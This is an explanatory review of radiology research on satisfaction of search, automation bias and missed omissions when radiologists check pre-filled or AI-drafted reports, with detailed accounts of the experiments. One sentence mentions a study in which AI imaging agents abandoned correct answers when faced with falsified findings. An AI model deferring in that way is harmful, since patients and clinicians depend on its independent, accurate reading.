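# Satisfaction of search and missed omissions when radiologists review pre-filled reports

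## What is a pre-populated report, and what are satisfaction of search and errors of omission?

A pre-populated report, or draft, is a radiology report that already contains text when the radiologist opens the case. The text may be a stock set of normal sentences, a form that software has filled in, or text that an AI system has written about the patient's images. The radiologist compares the draft with the images, edits it, and signs the final version, taking responsibility for it. A draft can report a nonexistent abnormality or omit a real one. Research on how people search images and work with automated aids gives some reason to think that radiologists will notice omissions less often than false findings. The terms used in that research are decades older than AI drafts, and radiologists, psychologists and software developers do not all use "omission" in the same way.

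### From image to report

*Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) divides reading an image into four steps: detection (noticing something that may matter), recognition (deciding that it is pathological), discrimination (identifying the type of lesion) and diagnosis. The later steps all depend on detection, so medical knowledge cannot make up for failing to notice an abnormality.

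Trainees often learn to search an image in a fixed order. On a chest X-ray, one common order starts at the base of the right lung, covers the right lung and then the left, and finishes with a second pass that compares the two sides. Experts tend to search freely instead. They pause their gaze in fewer places and cover less of the image because they have learned which areas usually matter. This makes them fast, but Waite and colleagues note that it can also lead them to miss unexpected findings.

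Nearly all radiology reports now have sections for clinical information, the examination protocol, the findings and a conclusion, according to the *ESR paper on structured reporting in radiology*, a position paper of the European Society of Radiology. Many radiologists call the conclusion the "impression". The article *Structured reporting* describes the traditional method, in which radiologists write down findings as they see them and then compose an impression that sums up the important ones and answers the referring doctor's question. With a pre-filled report, the draft text is written before the radiologist looks at the images.

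Reports also contain many sentences about normal findings, such as "No pneumothorax", to show the referring clinician that somebody checked. Brady (2018), in *Radiology reporting*, cites a survey in which half of the referring clinicians thought that the radiologist might not have looked at a feature if the report did not mention it. But these sentences can be written without checking. Brady quotes a complaint from 1983 about trainees who recite the regional anatomy as a "mindless litany", "unaccompanied by appropriate eye movements".

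### The kinds of pre-filled text

The simplest draft is the all-normal template, which *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes as standard practice. Its chest CT template has lines such as "Normal cardiac size" and "No pleural effusion or pneumothorax", and the radiologist replaces any that do not fit the patient. A radiologist who forgets to replace one of these will sign a false statement, but has no reason to treat the line as evidence about the patient, because the template is the same for everyone.

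A structured form has menus instead of sentences. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, used University Hospital Aachen's form for reporting bedside chest X-rays. It covers heart size and congestion, plus effusion, opacities and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) on each side, mostly on a scale from none to severe. Every line of the "empty" form starts at "none" or "normal". In the AI-prefilled version, the software's predictions replace those defaults.

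Jorg, Halfmann and colleagues (2024), in *A novel reporting workflow for automated integration of artificial intelligence results*, built a form of this kind at the university hospital in Mainz. The hospital's image archive forwards each chest X-ray to a commercial detection tool, which returns its results about five minutes after the examination. A converter then copies the findings into the form, with their locations and probabilities. The radiologist can correct a finding's details, add it to the final report or reject it, and enter anything the tool missed. On 60 test examinations, the tool marked 294 abnormalities, nearly five per X-ray, so a radiologist using such a form often starts with several findings already listed.

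The newest kind of pre-populated report is a draft written by AI. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, reported in June that the US Food and Drug Administration had granted breakthrough designation to two devices that interpret chest X-rays and draft the reports. The designation speeds up review but does not clear a product for sale. Older software highlighted a spot, which the radiologist then reviewed and wrote up. The new systems process the whole image and produce much of the text, but the radiologist still gives final approval. AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI* describes the same arrangement for First Read, Aidoc's drafting tool.

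An AI draft can look almost exactly like an edited template. In their experiment, Acosta and colleagues had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, insert findings into the all-normal template, and their reporting screen highlighted the abnormal text. If the software fails to insert a finding, the template's normal sentence stays in the draft without highlighting. The wording is unchanged, but the radiologist now has reason to read it as a result from the software.

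### What can be wrong with a draft

A chest X-ray might show both a small pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on the left and a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and chest wall) on the right. According to *Demystifying the persistent pneumothorax*, a pneumothorax appears as a white line at the edge of the lung, with no normal lung markings beyond it, and can be hard to identify on a portable X-ray.

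Suppose the draft lists the effusion correctly but contains nothing about the pneumothorax. It then has a missing finding, and the omission is silent. If the draft instead contains the sentence "No pneumothorax", the finding is still missing, but there is also a false normal statement. If the draft also includes "Consolidation in the right lower lobe" (fluid or pus filling the air spaces there) when that lobe is clear, it contains an invented finding.

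Developers who evaluate report-writing software make much the same distinction. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) treats "false prediction of finding" and "omission of finding" as separate types of error to insert into reports. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), an evaluation of a drafting system called MAIRA-X, counts omissions separately from errors in the sentences a report contains. Radiologists found at least one omission in 12.7% of the AI reports, and also in 8.0% of the reports that radiologists had originally written.

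The layout of the draft partly determines which kind of omission occurs. The Aachen form has no line for pneumothorax, so a pneumothorax that nobody adds is a silent omission. The chest CT template covers effusion and pneumothorax in one sentence. If the software overwrites that sentence with "Small left pleural effusion", it removes the only mention of pneumothorax, and a missed pneumothorax becomes a silent omission instead of a false normal statement.

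### Checking a statement and searching for an absence

The radiologist checks the invented consolidation by looking at the right lower lobe. The draft specifies where to look and what to look for, and the check ends once the radiologist decides whether the consolidation is there. The radiologist may still get it wrong, for instance by mistaking overlapping shadows for disease, but is at least looking in the right place.

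A silent omission gives no such help, because nothing in the text points to the edge of the right lung. The radiologist can find the pneumothorax only by searching the whole image, including the bones and upper abdomen, without knowing in advance whether there is anything to find. The Mainz form shows an invented finding beside a button for rejecting it, but has no entry for a missing finding until the radiologist makes one.

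A reader can look directly at an abnormality and still miss it. Researchers who track gaze call it a sampling error, or search error, when the eyes never land on the abnormality, and a recognition error when they land on it but the reader fails to recognise it. Many add a separate category, the decision error, for a reader who looks at the abnormality long enough to recognise it but dismisses it.

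The false normal statement falls between the other two in how easy it is to catch. "No pneumothorax" names a specific finding, which narrows the search to the edges of the lungs. But it may be one of a dozen similar sentences, most of them true, and a screen that highlights abnormal text leaves it unhighlighted. Checking a broader statement, such as "unremarkable" beside "upper abdomen", is hardly different from searching the region afresh, because it rules out every abnormality there.

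Some gap between missing and invented findings would therefore exist even if the draft did not influence readers. A faint pneumothorax is hard to see with or without a draft. To show that a draft reduces search, a study has to compare readers with and without the draft on the same images.

Studies use a few standard measures. Sensitivity is the share of abnormalities present that the reader reports. Specificity is the share of abnormality-free images (or locations) that the reader leaves unmarked. The catch rate is the share of a draft's errors of a given kind that the reader corrects before signing. Sensitivity can be high while the catch rate is low. Suppose 100 X-rays show a pneumothorax and the drafts mention it for 90 of them. If radiologists keep those 90 and add 3 of the other 10, sensitivity is 93%, but the catch rate for omitted pneumothoraces is only 30%.

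### Satisfaction of search

Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, defines satisfaction of search as an effect in which finding one target in an image can make a reader less likely to report a second target than if the second had been there alone. In the example, a radiologist who notices the effusion becomes less likely to report the pneumothorax than if the X-ray were identical but had no effusion.

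The name "satisfaction of search" comes from the 1960s, when the radiologists William Tuddenham and Marcus Smith suggested that a reader who had found one abnormality felt satisfied and stopped looking. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) recounts how later experiments cast doubt on this simple explanation and why psychologists now prefer the more neutral "subsequent search misses". Outside medicine, undergraduates who search for the letter T among L-shaped distractors also miss second targets, though estimates of how many depend on how researchers calculate the effect.

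In most of this work the reader finds A unaided, though in a few studies software marked suspicious places on the image. A draft supplies A, which may not have the same effects as finding it unaided. In one theory that Adamo and colleagues review, detecting the first target uses up attention and working memory, so a draft might leave the reader with more of both. In another, a found target primes the reader to look for similar things, and reading the words "pleural effusion" might do that just as well as seeing one.

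### Automation bias, omission errors and commission errors

The other body of research began outside medicine. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid failed to detect it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

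In one of their experiments, students flew a simulated aircraft and watched a set of gauges while an aid announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and a student who did not respond to one of them made an omission error. The aid also recommended six actions that the gauges contradicted, and a student who took one of them made a commission error. A second group worked without the aid and missed fewer of the six unannounced events, so the extra misses can be attributed to the aid rather than to ordinary inattention.

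Radiologists use "omission error" more broadly. Waite and colleagues apply it to any failure to notice a perceptible lesion, with or without an aid. Definitions of commission errors vary as well. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) tested AI agents in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* and counted only cases in which the agent had the right answer and then gave it up. Skitka's wider definition suits draft reports better, because a radiologist who begins with the draft may never have formed a separate opinion.

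In Skitka's terms, a radiologist who signs off the invented consolidation makes a commission error, and one who overlooks the pneumothorax because the draft doesn't mention it makes an omission error. Leaving "No pneumothorax" in the report has features of both, because the software failed to detect the pneumothorax and the radiologist accepted a statement that the image contradicts.

### Two effects that look alike

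Suppose that radiologists who start from a draft listing only the effusion miss the pneumothorax more often than colleagues who start from a blank page. The listed effusion may have drawn their attention away from the rest of the image, an effect that resembles satisfaction of search. Alternatively, they may have taken the absence of a pneumothorax from the draft as a sign that there was none. This effect belongs with omission errors, because leaving the pneumothorax out would have lowered its detection whatever else the draft listed.

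An ordinary draft brings both effects into play, so a comparison with a blank page cannot tell them apart. Four starting points for the same X-ray could:

| What the radiologist starts from | Pull of the listed effusion | Reassurance about the pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| Blank page | No | No |
| Empty draft from software that checks for both conditions | No | Yes |
| Note of the effusion from software that checks only for effusions | Yes | No |
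| Draft listing the effusion, from software that checks for both | Yes | Yes |

In the first two cases, the radiologist can still find the effusion unaided, and ordinary satisfaction of search may follow. The comparison therefore measures only the added effect of listing the effusion. A fuller test would include X-rays that show a pneumothorax alone.

The two effects also lead to different predictions. If listed findings cause misses by drawing the radiologist's attention, a draft that wrongly lists no findings should do little harm. If the draft causes misses by reassuring the radiologist, an empty draft could be as harmful as one that lists the effusion, and the harm should grow with the radiologist's trust in the software. The all-normal template should then be fairly safe, even though it also says "No pneumothorax", because the radiologist knows that sentence was there before anyone took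 the X-ray.

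## How is satisfaction of search measured, and how large is it?

When Tuddenham and Smith described satisfaction of search in the 1960s, nobody had tested it in a laboratory. Researchers could not use ordinary X-rays to establish whether it existed, because a patient with two abnormalities may be sicker than a patient with one, the image may be more cluttered, and the abnormality that readers miss may be the fainter of the two. To show that one abnormality makes readers miss another, researchers need two versions of the same image that differ only in whether the first abnormality is present.

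### The same X-ray with and without a nodule

Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990), in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, made such pairs by adding an abnormality to existing X-rays. Many later radiology experiments follow their design:

1. The researchers collect chest X-rays, some with a "native" abnormality that the patient really had and some without.
2. They copy each X-ray and add a simulated lung nodule (a small round spot) to the copy, away from any native abnormality.
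3. Radiologists read both versions and rate their confidence in the abnormalities they report.
4. The researchers set aside the responses to the nodule and compare the ratings for the native abnormalities.

In their 2021 review, Adamo and colleagues explain that researchers chose nodules because few other abnormalities looked realistic when simulated. AuntMinnie's *A checklist* describes a typical set of 57 X-rays: 30 with subtle but clinically important native abnormalities and 27 with none. The researchers need those 27 to measure false alarms. Reporting a fracture on one of them is a false alarm, but reporting the added nodule does not count either way.

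The confidence ratings help separate a radiologist's accuracy from their willingness to report abnormalities. Counting every rating above 20% as a report might give 60% hits and 15% false alarms, while counting only ratings above 80% might give 35% hits and 3% false alarms. Plotting hits against false alarms for every possible cutoff produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is 0.5 for a reader who guesses and 1 for a reader who never confuses abnormal X-rays with normal ones. Readers who become more cautious move to a different point on the same curve, while readers who become less accurate have a lower curve.

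In the 1990 experiment, adding nodules reduced the average area under the readers' ROC curves for native abnormalities (p = 0.025). When the team pooled all the readers' ratings into one curve, the drop in area was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08), although a second measure of accuracy still fell (p = 0.047). Some standard ROC curves wrongly dip below chance, so Berbaum (2000), in *Proper ROC analysis and joint ROC analysis of the satisfaction of search*, checked whether the result depended on how researchers fit the curves. He used curves that avoid this problem to reanalyse data from an earlier chest experiment, and repeated the experiment with new readers. Adding nodules reduced the area under the curve in both the reanalysis and the repeat experiment.

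Measuring the effect can also change how people read. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991) found the effect again in *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*, but interrupting the readers' search to measure it lowered their accuracy. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum's team asked 20 observers to say what they were attending to as they read 58 chest X-rays. Talking aloud reduced the number of satisfaction-of-search errors, according to the review by Adamo and colleagues.

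### Worse detection or more caution?

Berbaum's group later distinguished two patterns. In a Type I effect, hits fall but false alarms do not, which means readers are worse at telling abnormal X-rays from normal ones. In a Type II effect, hits and false alarms both fall because readers are more reluctant to report anything.

*Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015) repeated the chest experiment with digital images instead of film. Twenty radiologists read 64 X-rays with and without an added nodule. Half of the X-rays had native abnormalities, such as pneumothorax, rib fractures and gallstones. The nodules did not affect accuracy (p = 0.93). At a false-alarm rate of 10%, readers detected about 33% of the native abnormalities with or without the added nodule. But the nodules made readers more reluctant to report the native abnormalities (p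 < 0.001).

In *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography*, Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment with 20 radiologists near the end of a workday and again found greater reluctance. The table gives hit and false-alarm rates midway between readers' strictest and most lenient cutoffs.

| Chest experiment | Hits without nodule | Hits with nodule | False alarms without nodule | False alarms with nodule |
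|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, 1990 and 2000 (reanalysed in 2015) | 52% | 45% | 18.5% | 15% |
| Digital, 2015 | 35% | 29% | 11.5% | 7.5% |
| Digital, end of workday | 39% | 33% | 10% | 5% |

The hit rate fell by six or seven percentage points in every row. Greater caution can explain the whole loss in the digital experiments. In the film experiments, readers became more cautious and also less accurate. Adamo and colleagues class the early chest results as mainly Type I, but the 2015 reanalysis suggests they were a mixture.

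Nobody knows why the pattern changed. Berbaum and colleagues suggest that changes in radiologists' training and practice may explain it. Film had given way to digital images, and doctors were ordering many more CT scans, so radiologists may have come to expect less of a chest X-ray. The newer pattern seems repeatable. In *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities*, 20 radiologists who followed a spoken checklist also became more reluctant to report other abnormalities when a nodule was present. However, overlapping teams ran all three digital experiments with the same numbers of readers and images, so the confirmation is less independent than it may appear.

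If radiologists who start from a pre-populated report add fewer real findings, they may be detecting less or they may have become warier of adding anything. To tell which, a study also has to count the false findings they add. This distinction matters more for research than for the patient, for whom a pneumothorax left out of the report is a missed finding whatever the reason.

### Abdominal and trauma images

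In the abdominal experiments, the distraction was contrast material, which radiologists sometimes give patients to make certain structures stand out on an X-ray. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, in *Cause of satisfaction of search effects in contrast studies of the abdomen*, start from the observation that readers of contrast examinations report fewer abnormalities outside the intestine, even ones that are visible without contrast. This can happen even when the contrast material reveals no disease. The comparison is less clean than in the chest experiments, though, because contrast changes the image in more ways than an added nodule does.

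For trauma, Berbaum, El-Khoury and colleagues (1994), in *Missed fractures resulting from satisfaction of search effect*, assembled 65 simulated patients from real people's X-rays that looked as if they belonged together. Forty-six of the simulated patients had a subtle target fracture on one X-ray. In one condition, their other X-rays showed no fractures; in the other, the team replaced one of those X-rays with an image that showed a second fracture. The image with the target fracture was the same in both conditions. Readers were less accurate on the target fracture in the cases where they reported the other one.

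This result extends the effect beyond a single image, which matters for drafts because a written finding is not on the image either. But the drop applies to cases that the researchers selected based on what readers had reported, and such selection can create problems.

### How counting only second targets exaggerates the effect

The 1990 chest analysis included every X-ray, even those on which the reader had missed the nodule. It therefore measured how much an additional abnormality reduces detection overall, but could not show that finding the nodule caused the loss. Adamo and colleagues point out that an additional target might interfere even if the reader does not find it first, which they call a "mere presence effect".

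Many psychologists tried to isolate the effect of finding one target by counting only the trials in which people found that target first. They then compared the hit rate for the other target in those trials with its hit rate when it appeared alone. *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* (Becker, Anderson and Brascamp, 2020) shows that this comparison can produce an apparent effect where none exists.

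Suppose 100 X-rays each show both an effusion and a pneumothorax. Readers always find the effusion, and they find the pneumothorax 60% of the time whether or not there is an effusion. They therefore find the pneumothorax on 60 of the X-rays, noticing the effusion first on 48 of those and the pneumothorax first on the other 12.

Counting only the X-rays on which readers found the effusion first removes those 12 successes. All 40 misses remain, because the effusion was the only thing readers found on those X-rays. The hit rate for the pneumothorax becomes 48 out of 88, or 54.5%, which looks like a drop of 5.5 percentage points from the 60% for a pneumothorax alone. The effusion had no effect, though. The rate is lower because the calculation leaves out the cases in which the pneumothorax was easiest to find.

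In general, let P(A) be the hit rate for target A when it appears alone, and let s be the share of cases with both targets found in which A came second. If finding one target has no influence on finding the other, the expected second-target hit rate is

P(A)s / [P(A)s + 1 − P(A)]

With P(A) = 0.6 and s = 0.8, this gives 0.48 / 0.88, or 0.545. The hit rate for the other target cancels out. If readers found only 90% of the effusions, both the 48 and the 40 would shrink by a tenth, and the ratio would stay the same.

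The bias grows as the order becomes less predictable. If each target comes second half the time, the expected rate drops to 43%, a false effect of 17 points. If A always comes second, s equals 1 and the bias disappears. Experiments with drafts can therefore avoid the bias if radiologists read the draft before the image, so that the listed finding always comes first, and the researchers count all the cases.

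To correct older experiments, Becker and colleagues compare the observed second-target hit rate with the rate expected from the formula instead of with P(A). They estimate s either from the order in which people found the two targets or from search times on single-target trials. To get s from search times, they pair every successful search for A with every successful search for B and count how often A took longer.

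They first applied the correction to two of their own experiments, in which 59 students in total searched for the letters T and O among 24 items. The usual calculation gave a significant drop for both letters in both experiments. With the correction, the drop vanished, and the data favoured no effect over an effect by at least 4.5 to 1.

### Four calculations on the same data

The effect survived the correction in another dataset. In an experiment by Adamo, Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff, 30 people searched for Ts among L-shaped distractors. Some Ts were dark and easy to see, and others were faint. The researchers measured how much a dark T reduced detection of a faint one. Adamo and colleagues set out four ways of calculating the result:

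| Trials with both Ts that count | Hit rate for faint Ts compared with | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Dark T found, in either order | All trials with a faint T alone | 0.93 |
| Dark T found first | All trials with a faint T alone | 1.63 |
| Dark T found first | Trials with a faint T alone in the same layout | 1.50 |
| Dark T found first | Rate expected if detections are independent | 0.95 |

Cohen's d here is the average drop divided by how much the drop varies from person to person. A value of 0.95 is large, but d depends on both the size and the consistency of the drop, so we can't work out from d alone how many extra targets people missed.

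The third calculation was an earlier attempt to remove the bias. For every image with two Ts, the experimenters made matching images in which a distractor replaced one of them, and they compared only images with the same layout. This would work if layout determined how hard a target was to find. Becker and colleagues tested this on layouts in which people found the faint T before the dark one. When each T appeared alone, people found the faint one faster in fewer than half of those layouts. Much of the difficulty therefore varies from moment to moment, perhaps with a lapse of attention, and matching the images cannot remove that variation.

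The first and last results are close because, if detections are independent, excluding trials in which people missed the dark T removes hits and misses for the faint T in the same proportion, so the expected hit rate does not change. The bias comes from requiring that people find the dark T first. As a check, Becker and colleagues also counted every trial with two Ts, regardless of what people found or when. People were still worse at detecting the faint T than when it appeared alone (d = 0.79).

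Becker and colleagues suspect selection bias in the trauma experiment. They quote a passage, apparently from the paper reporting it, which says that the effect was not significant across all cases and became significant only in the 85% where readers had reported the distracting fracture. By their own model, though, excluding the other cases should not create a false effect, because the exclusion does not depend on which fracture the reader found first. It could still exaggerate the effect if finding the target fracture made some readers miss the distracting one. The result is also weaker evidence than the chest experiments, which counted everything, because it appeared only after the researchers narrowed the sample.

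### Experienced and novice readers of virtual mammograms

Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023) report a much larger drop in *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*. They generated artificial breast images with up to two lesions, each either a mass or a calcification (a small calcium deposit). Fifteen images had two lesions, 30 matching images had one of those lesions removed, and seven had none. The participants were 34 residents, fellows and radiologists with experience of breast imaging, and 42 undergraduates without any. They clicked on the lesions they found, with no time limit for each image.

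Participants found 52.2% of single lesions but only 29.6% of second lesions, a drop of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was about the same in both groups. Experienced readers were faster but found no more lesions than the students.

Students and experienced readers differed in which second lesions they found. After finding one lesion, students found 36.7% of second lesions of the same type but only 18.9% of those of the other type. Experienced readers found almost equal shares, 29.4% and 29.8%. A student who had just found a mass was therefore likely to miss a calcification, while training seems to have protected experienced readers from this weakness.

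The 22.6-point drop is probably too large, since the team used the matched-image calculation that Becker and colleagues had criticised. If the two lesions in an image were equally easy to find, each would come second about half the time. With P(A) = 0.522 and s = 0.5, the formula gives an expected second-lesion rate of about 35% even without satisfaction of search. On this rough estimate, selection could account for about 17 of the 22.6 points, leaving about six.

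The task was also unlike ordinary reading. All masses were identical, as were all calcifications, and the software placed them at random, so knowing where disease usually appears helped little. Participants could not zoom or adjust the contrast. Students matched experienced readers, which suggests that the task made little use of radiological skill, so we cannot safely conclude that experience gives no protection in the clinic.

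The size of the effect depends on the format of the images and on what readers expect. In related work on breast images published by SPIE, the effect was smaller when observers searched segmented 3D images than when they searched 2D ones. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues found in *Probing Satisfaction of Search Using a Laboratory Analog of Medical Image Analysis* that the effect also changed with how often two targets appeared together. An experiment in which many images contain two lesions may therefore give a poor estimate of the effect in a clinic where few do.

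### Does it cause a third of reading errors?

Adamo and colleagues write that these errors can account for up to one-third of certain radiological reading errors. The source is a 1997 paper by Anbari and West, listed in the references of the handbook chapter *Satisfaction of Search in Radiology* (2018) as "Cervical spine trauma radiography: sources of false-negative diagnoses". The figure therefore applies to missed injuries on neck X-rays after trauma, where a patient often has several injuries at once, and not to radiology as a whole.

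A share of this kind is also hard to interpret, because a radiologist who reports one fracture and misses another might have missed the second anyway. The chest experiments allow a better estimate because they show how often readers miss the same abnormality without the nodule. In the film experiments, readers missed 48% of native abnormalities without a nodule and almost 55% with one, so the nodule accounts for about 12% of the misses on X-rays that had both. In the two digital experiments, the corresponding share is 8% or 9%. The share would be lower among all missed abnormalities, because many patients have only one abnormality.

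## Do readers stop looking after the first finding, or look and fail to see?

Adding a nodule to a chest X-ray lowers the hit rate for other abnormalities by six or seven percentage points, but hit rates don't show why. Radiologists may stop searching before they reach the second abnormality, or they may look at it and fail to recognise it. Urging radiologists to search for longer when they review pre-filled reports would help only if they stop too soon.

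### Four explanations

The oldest explanation is early termination, Tuddenham and Smith's idea that a satisfied reader stops looking.

Berbaum's group later suggested two other explanations. One is perceptual set, in which a reader who has found one abnormality starts looking for more of the same. For example, a radiologist who has just found a rib fracture checks the other ribs and overlooks a nodule. The other is resource depletion, in which the first abnormality takes up attention and working memory (the few things a person can hold in mind at once), so the reader keeps looking but is less able to recognise anything else.

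In their 2021 review, Adamo and colleagues tried to combine these ideas in an "attentional template theory". An attentional template is a mental picture of what a person is looking for. People can keep a familiar template in long-term memory, where holding it takes little effort. According to the theory, finding a target brings that target into working memory as a new template. Until this template fades, the searcher favours similar targets and has less capacity to recognise others. Adamo called an earlier version "Flux Capacitor theory" in the dissertation *Grabbing Your Attention*.

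| Explanation | Why the reader misses the second abnormality | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Early termination | The reader stops before finding it | Less searching after the first find, and more misses among people who stop sooner |
| Perceptual set | It does not resemble the first | More misses when the two abnormalities differ |
| Resource depletion | The reader has too little attention or memory left to recognise it | More misses under extra mental load, and fewer when the reader can forget the first abnormality |
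| Attentional template | The first abnormality has become the thing to look for | More misses when the two differ, with the difference shrinking over time |

The explanations are compatible, and more than one could operate in the same reading.

### How long do readers keep looking?

If readers stop early, they should spend less time on X-rays with two abnormalities. Berbaum and colleagues tested this in their 1991 chest experiment with ten observers. In a typical 46-second reading, observers found the added nodule at 18 seconds and the native abnormality at 25 seconds. They spent the same total time on X-rays with two abnormalities, one or none, and they found native abnormalities no later when the nodule was present.

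This result did much to discredit the early-termination explanation, but total time is a poor measure of search. A reader who finds a nodule also has to examine and report it. If that takes five seconds and the total time stays the same, the reader has spent five seconds less on the rest of the image. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to the older timing studies in *Satisfaction of search*. Even Berbaum's team linked the 1991 results partly to "strategic halting of search".

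CT scans make it easier to separate time spent on a finding from time spent searching elsewhere, because a nodule appears on only some slices. *Satisfaction of Search from Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography* (Caldwell, Ellingson and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments in which Berbaum's group added nodules to chest CTs read by 32 residents and fellows. According to Hollingworth and colleagues' summary of the timing data, readers spent about 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained the nodule and about 12 seconds less on the others, with no significant change in total time. Trainees, at least, therefore shifted some of their time from the rest of the chest to the slices with the nodule.

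The CT experiments also suggest that reduced search could explain the "caution" that Berbaum's group found in its digital chest experiments. With nodules present, the CT readers missed more native abnormalities but also raised fewer false alarms, and the area under their ROC curves did not change. Reluctance to report could produce this pattern, but so could inspecting less of the scan, because the reader would come across fewer real abnormalities and fewer misleading shadows. In the CT data, stricter reporting and shorter search occurred together. We don't know whether this also happened in the digital chest experiments. Krupinski's team found no change in viewing time that would explain the shift toward caution, but viewing time may not reveal reduced search there either.

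Samuel and colleagues (1995), in *Mechanism of Satisfaction of Search*, found that radiologists spent less time searching chest X-rays that had more than one abnormality. However, the eight radiologists had at most 30 seconds per X-ray and ran out of time on more than 80% of trials, so Adamo and colleagues consider the timing result hard to interpret.

### Where do their eyes go?

Eye tracking can show whether a reader's gaze ever reached the abnormality they missed. In some of the earliest work of this kind, Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists' gaze as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes how Kundel and Nodine sorted the misses into three types. A miss was a sampling error if the radiologist's gaze never paused within 2.8 degrees of the nodule. If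 it did pause there, the miss was a recognition error when the pause was shorter than 600 milliseconds and a decision error when it was longer.

About 30% of the misses were sampling errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors, so radiologists look at most of the nodules they miss, whatever else is on the image. Researchers can only learn about satisfaction of search by comparing how radiologists look at the same abnormality with and without another one present.

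In *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1998) tracked the gaze of 20 radiologists on ten chest X-rays, nine of them with native abnormalities. They showed each X-ray with and without an added nodule. Radiologists detected fewer native abnormalities when the nodule was there, yet they looked at the ones they missed for about as long with the nodule (7.8 seconds) as without it (7.45 seconds). In another comparison, they looked for 9.4 seconds at abnormalities they missed with the nodule present and 9.5 seconds at abnormalities they detected without it. Ten X-rays is a small set, but these radiologists clearly did look at the abnormalities they missed.

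Under the 600-millisecond rule, a miss after seven seconds of gaze counts as a decision error, which implies that the radiologist considered the abnormality and dismissed it. But when Berbaum and colleagues asked radiologists to talk aloud, most of the remaining errors seemed to come from failing to recognise the abnormality, not from deciding against it. Some abnormalities also take longer to recognise than others, so any single cutoff will misclassify some errors. The talk-aloud evidence is limited, though, because talking reduced the effect it was supposed to explain.

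Samuel and colleagues found that radiologists missed subtle nodules more often when the X-ray also showed a native abnormality (p < 0.005), but the nodules did not reduce detection of native abnormalities. In Berbaum's experiments, by contrast, the nodule was the distraction. Samuel's team concluded that obvious abnormalities interfere with the detection of subtle ones but not the reverse, which could account for both results. According to Adamo and colleagues, Samuel's radiologists had fixated on about 90% of the targets they missed. They looked at missed nodules for a prolonged time only when the X-ray was otherwise normal, and soon looked away when it showed another abnormality.

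Adamo and colleagues argue that when a reader looks at a target and still misses it, the miss is not evidence that readers stop searching early, because the reader was still searching. I think that claim is slightly too strong.

A reader may need to look at a faint abnormality several times to notice it, and stopping early prevents the later looks. The reader's gaze may also have crossed the second abnormality before they found the first.

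On other kinds of image, readers often do fail to look. When Berbaum and colleagues tracked the gaze of ten radiologists reading abdominal examinations, the radiologists spent significantly less time on regions without contrast material than on the same regions of plain X-rays. Misses on contrast examinations were mostly failures to scan the region, while those on plain X-rays were mostly failures of recognition and decision. The study used patients whose contrast examinations had produced the largest drops in performance in an earlier experiment, so it helps explain the effect but doesn't show how common it is.

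Radiologists can also fail to look at a lesion on CT when no other abnormality distracts them. In *Searching in Three Dimensions*, Drew, Vo and colleagues (2011) found that radiologists who miss lesions on chest CTs have often never looked directly at them. Drew and colleagues suggest that a reader who pauses on a slice while scrolling may overestimate how much of it they have searched.

Whether readers stop looking or fail to see seems to depend on how much there is to look at. A radiologist can cover most of a single chest X-ray in under a minute, and when a nodule causes them to miss another abnormality, they have usually looked at it. Nobody can look directly at every part of every CT slice, so time spent on one finding leaves other regions unexamined.

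### Similar targets and limited memory

The best evidence for perceptual set comes from simulated baggage screening. Adamo and colleagues describe an experiment by Biggs and others with nearly 100 possible targets. People missed the second target less often when it shared a colour or category with the first, and least often when the two were identical. But they still missed some identical targets, so perceptual set cannot be the whole explanation.

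In radiology, the evidence is thinner. One experiment on trauma patients found a smaller effect when both fractures were minor than when one was major and the other minor. But fractures of similar severity do not necessarily look alike, and a later experiment went against this result. In *Satisfaction of search for subtle skeletal fractures*, Berbaum reports that adding a major injury did not reduce detection of subtle fractures. In the virtual mammogram study by Adamo, Roque and colleagues, students were much better at finding a second lesion when it was the same type as the first, but experienced readers were not, so perceptual set may matter mainly for novices.

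Resource depletion has more support, almost all of it from laboratory searches for letters. In *Memory for found targets interferes with subsequent performance in multiple-target visual search*, Cain and Mitroff (2013) changed targets after people found them. People found more of the remaining targets if the first one disappeared or turned a distinctive colour, but not if it was replaced by a random distractor. The replacement removed an eye-catching object, but people presumably still had to remember which item they had already dealt with. Cain and Mitroff concluded that the burden on memory matters more than how strongly the found target attracts attention.

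Adamo and colleagues describe a follow-up in which the search ended as soon as a person found one target. The same display came back a few trials later without that target, and people found the remaining one as often as if it had always been alone. Clutter around a target reduced detection only if the person had already found another target.

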